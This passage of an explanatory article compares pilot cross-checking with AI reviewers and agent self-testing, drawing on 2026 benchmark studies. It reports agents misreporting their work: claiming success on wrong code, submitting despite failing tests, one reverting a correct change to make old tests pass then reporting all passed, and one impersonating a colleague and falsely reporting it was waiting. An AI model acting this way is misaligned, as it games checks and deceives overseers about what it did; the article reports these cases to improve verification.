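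False objections are a particular problem in some kinds of work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the reviewers to give their reasoning before their verdict improved their reviews more than any other change tested. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), by contrast, clearly false objections made up less than 10% of most systems' comments on research papers with no planted errors. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers.

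### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to hide earlier verdicts from the checker, which is more reliable than telling it to ignore them. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, a warning kept GPT-4.1's average accuracy from falling when it classified marketing messages, but did not reduce the effect of an earlier score when it rated a summary.

Requiring the checker to answer independently first is not enough if it can change its answer later. The models in both of Qu and Hu's experiments answered before they read the wrong answers, and still deferred to them. The software should therefore save the checker's first verdict and treat any disagreement in it as an objection, even if the checker changes its mind after reading the other agents' views.

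Asking models to think again helps them resist bad advice, but it can also make them ignore good advice. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider after reading six wrong replies, the share of correct answers the models abandoned fell from 63.9% to 41.2%. But when all six replies were right, the share of wrong answers they corrected fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Ignoring good advice matters less for a checker whose first verdict is already on record than for a doer that has to respond to criticism.

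*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when judges relied on a faulty record instead of the documents. Warning them that the record might be wrong or incomplete helped three of the four judges catch errors again, but their false alarms also returned.

A doer can protect correct work by writing down what it has tested before it reads a complaint. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When they first recorded what they had tested, the rate fell to between 23% and 50%. One model also completed 14 of 20 tasks instead of 11, though 20 tasks are too few to show a reliable gain. The agents could still respond to valid bug reports, and when a complaint contradicted their tests, they could ask for a failing case before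 changing the code.

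## Checks that bring in evidence from outside

If the first officer says "flaps set" and the captain repeats it without looking, the captain will be wrong whenever the first officer is. If the captain reads the flap gauge instead, the captain's answer depends on where the flaps are. The pilots may share habits and expectations, but these don't affect the gauge reading.

An AI checker can gain independence in the same way. A developer can reduce what the checker shares with the doer by changing its model or hiding the conversation, but the checker may still only read the code and judge whether it looks right. If both models believe that every fourth year is a leap year, a second reading of the code probably won't catch the mistake, but the checker can find it by using a published calendar, which shows that 2100 isn't a leap year.

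### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much outside evidence helps coding agents. They turned parts of the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Ten agents worked through every chain. Each request came in a fresh conversation, and the agent had to build on whatever code the previous request had left. After each request, the researchers ran tests written by the projects' developers. The agents never saw these tests or their results.

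Starting from correct code, the agents completed about 95% of requests. But only 51% of chains ended with every test passing, and only 39% had no errors at any point. Much of this drop would occur even if errors did no further damage, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The errors did cause further failures, though. Three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code and from code containing an error they hadn't noticed. They failed 6% to 14% of the time with the correct code and 22% to 29% with the faulty code, though for one of the three the difference could be due to chance. Agents also rarely fixed old errors. Of the tests that failed at some point, only 14% to 33%, depending on the model, ever passed again.

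Who had written the code mattered much less. When tests had confirmed all the earlier work, agents did at most 4 percentage points worse on their own code than on the developers' code.

### Reviewers that could run the code

A second agent might have found these errors, so Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 pieces of code. Half were wrong, with 109 from each model. The other half were correct versions that the same models had written for the same requests in other attempts. The reviewer did not know which model had written the code. Each reviewer worked in a fresh environment where it could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. Reviewers ran tests that exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews.

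Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three strict models rejected more of the wrong code, but also 41% to 58% of the correct code. The table shows the two extremes of each group.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (m) | Correct code rejected (f) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
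| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

The best of these reviewers did little better than a coin toss, which has a J of 0. If 90% of the code were correct before review, about 92% of the code that Claude Opus 5.5 passed would be correct.

The strict models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they were mainly more lenient with their own work. They could hardly tell correct code from wrong code in either case.

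The errors in this experiment were probably harder to find than average, because whoever wrote the code had usually run tests before submitting it. Some of the wrong code also did what was requested but broke an older feature, which a reviewer focused on the request could easily miss.

Some of the developers' tests may also have been unfair. Across the whole benchmark, an AI judge that re-ran disputed failures attributed 795 of 4,787 (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Even if 17% of the "wrong" code in the review experiment should have passed, every lenient model would still have accepted at least 72% of the remaining wrong code.

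### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next tried giving the agents very little help. Whenever requested features were failing after any request but the last, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent then had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain across the ten models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of them it was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, restarting the conversation without the message did not help, so the agents needed the information in the message.

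The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. The agent making a repair no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it had to work out again how the code fitted together.

The message helped much more when it also named the failing tests. The next table shows how many errors the agents repaired with that message, and how many they repaired when the researchers only repeated the bare message.

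| Model | Where the repair took place | Bare message, once | Failing tests named, once | Bare message, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight rounds |
| Kimi K3 | Same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fresh conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Fresh conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four rounds |

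In the same conversation, three or four rounds of the bare message achieved about as much as naming the failed tests once, but four rounds in a fresh conversation fell well short. However, agents that knew which tests had failed changed more code and broke a working feature in about 12% of repairs, compared with 5% to 7% after the bare message.

The researchers also sent false alarms at random after correct work. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of 100 chains with no messages and 64% with accurate messages. It still completed 64% when one in ten correct submissions received a false alarm, but 53% when half did. GPT-5.6 completed 44% with no messages, 60% with accurate messages, and 58% and 47% at the lower and higher false-alarm rates.

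In these runs, where the conversation continued, the agents nearly always changed something in response to a false alarm, but they broke correct code less than 2% of the time. This rate is c in the earlier formula for the final error rate. At the higher rate of false alarms, each chain had seven or eight, which together ruined 10% to 12% of the chains. In fresh conversations, a false alarm broke a working feature more often, 4% to 11% of the time.

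A strict AI reviewer would therefore be a poor source for this message. It flags about half of correct work as wrong, and at that false-alarm rate the two models kept only 3 or 4 points of the improvement. The messages in the false-alarm experiment also flagged every failed request, whereas the strict reviewers missed 40% to 55% of wrong code.

### When tests repeat the doer's mistake

The agents ran some kind of test before 97% of their submissions. But 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run were wrong, almost the same as the 8.6% for all submissions. A passing run came before 59% of the wrong submissions and, these figures imply, about 61% of the correct ones.

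Testing may still have helped, because agents can fix the errors their tests reveal before they submit, and those errors never appear in the count. But once an agent has submitted its work, a developer learns almost nothing more from knowing that the agent's own tests passed.

A test compares what a program does with what it should do. Running the program gives evidence of what it does, but the expected result comes from whoever wrote the test. If an agent thinks every fourth year is a leap year, it will write a date function that wrongly accepts 29 February 2100 and a test that expects it to, so the test will pass.

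Agents also tend to test only what they have just written. In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 added three ways for a programmer to register a command. It was then asked, in a fresh conversation, to make the three work together. It redesigned them, tested the combination and reported success, but two of them no longer worked on their own.

Tests that somebody else wrote can mislead an agent if they are out of date. In one case, Claude Fable 5 found that two of a project's old tests failed, although it had not touched the code they covered. They failed because the code's behaviour had been deliberately changed for an earlier request. The agent undid that correct change to make the old tests pass, then reported that all 87 tests passed.

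Having another agent write the tests avoids some of these problems, but those tests can reject correct solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program, called a verifier, that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The models' verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

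The best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. Its J of 0.62 is far higher than that of any of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers. But the researchers had constructed the invalid solutions, for example by leaving out a step or adding an obvious cheat, and these may be easier to detect than mistakes a doer made and didn't notice.

One task was to submit a customer's credit card application and record why an account had closed. The agent wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations, but the list omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set used that lookup, so the verifier rejected them all. The agent's own trial solution didn't use the lookup, so more trials of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

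In records from nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they received. A developer can detect such a verifier by testing it on one solution known to be correct. But finding a verifier that accepts one standard solution and rejects unusual ones takes more work.

### What agents say they have checked

Yin and colleagues also examined 16 faulty verifiers closely. In eight cases, the agent had never gotten a correct solution to pass and reported this in its final message. A developer who read the messages would have known not to rely on those eight verifiers.

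Agents are not always so candid. Cuadron and Gupta cite three other studies from 2026, by Mehta, by Advani, and by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents reported wrong work as complete. Their own data help distinguish false claims of success from false claims of having checked. In their sample of 300 wrong and 300 correct submissions by five models, the agents had run tests before 299 of the wrong ones, so an agent that said it had tested its work was nearly always telling the truth.

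The agents' conclusions from the tests were less reliable. They claimed success in 79% of the wrong submissions. This included 61% where the last test run had passed and 18% where it had failed or its result was unclear. The unsupported claims in this second group were about as common in correct submissions (20%), so they were not a sign that the work was wrong. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions, the agent submitted its work even though the last mention in its own output of a test that later failed in the researchers' check had reported a failure.

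Such claims are easier to check when an agent makes them than when a pilot does. Berman could only guess from the direction of a pilot's head whether the pilot had looked at a switch, but software can log every command an agent runs. Comparing the agent's final message with the log would show whether it ran the tests it reports, but not whether those tests checked the right thing.

An agent can also misreport the state of the world because it never rechecks it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A checker that read only these reports would have thought the agent was simply waiting, but the chat record showed that Turner had never received the question.

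In other cases, no agent produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer.

### Making pilots look

Several of the countermeasures Dismukes and Berman propose make pilots look at the aircraft before they answer. In a procedure called "point and shoot", one pilot points at a new altitude setting and the other reads it aloud. At some airlines the second pilot points too. Pointing serves the same purpose as touching a control, which Degani and Wiener recommended.

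Dismukes and Berman also want a separate reply for each component. One airline's checklist had the item "Hydraulics", with the reply "Checked and On". Pilots were supposed to look at the gauges on the front panel and the pump switches overhead, but some looked only at the switches. The reply "Gauges checked and switches on" would make the gauges harder to forget.

Another item, "Pressurization", covered four switches and two indicators with the single reply "Checked". Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting it in two and having the pilot read out the actual pressure difference. But a longer list gives the crew more items to miss.

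Pilots also make their own reminders. Some switch on the taxi light when a controller clears them to land, so they can later tell from the switch whether they have clearance. The switch stays on even if a distraction, which could affect both pilots, makes them forget. But of the several pilots Berman saw using this reminder, only one looked at the switch at a fixed point in the approach.

Electronic checklists already show the crew which items are left, and Dismukes and Berman expected later versions to alert crews that had skipped a whole list, as the crew at Detroit did. They also warned that pilots might come to set up the aircraft less carefully, relying on the display and its sensors to find what they had missed.

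Nobody knows how much these measures would help. Dismukes and Berman did not test them, and only one of the 60 flights Berman observed had an electronic checklist.

EASA did not find enough evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two in a present-day cockpit, even in cruise. Automation could in principle take over all of the second pilot's checking, but a sensor that reads the flap position for the checklist would still depend on the remaining pilot to work out the right setting.

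### What each check costs

All these checks cost something, and each leaves some errors that the doer and checker can share.

| Check | Main cost | Error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots point at the item or read it aloud | A few seconds | Both have the wrong setting in mind |
| A separate reply for each component | A longer list | Both see the value they expect |
| A checklist that senses the setting | Equipment, and perhaps a less careful flow | The crew worked out the wrong setting |
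| Takeoff warning | Nuisance alarms | The warning has failed silently |
| Review by another model that can run the code | A model session for each change, and false alarms | Neither model thinks of the case that fails |
| Tests the doer writes | Little, since agents already run them | The test contains the doer's own mistake |
| Tests another agent writes | Rejected valid work | Both agents misread the request |
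| Tests the project's developers write | Writing the tests and keeping them up to date | No test covers the feature that broke |
| A person trying out the result | That person's time | The fault doesn't show in ordinary use |

Once good tests exist, running them is very cheap. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one check with the developers' tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, or two cents for a chain of 20 requests, not counting the cost of writing the tests. The agents' own model use cost an average of $9 to $22 a chain, depending on the model.

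A person who tries out a new feature can send the "verification failed" message without writing any tests, and can often say what went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta recommend trying the feature before giving the agent the next request, while no other code depends on the mistake. The person still has to know what the feature should do. In the benchmark, developers had in most cases settled this years earlier, when they wrote the original code and its tests. For new work, somebody has to decide what the correct result is before anyone can check for it.
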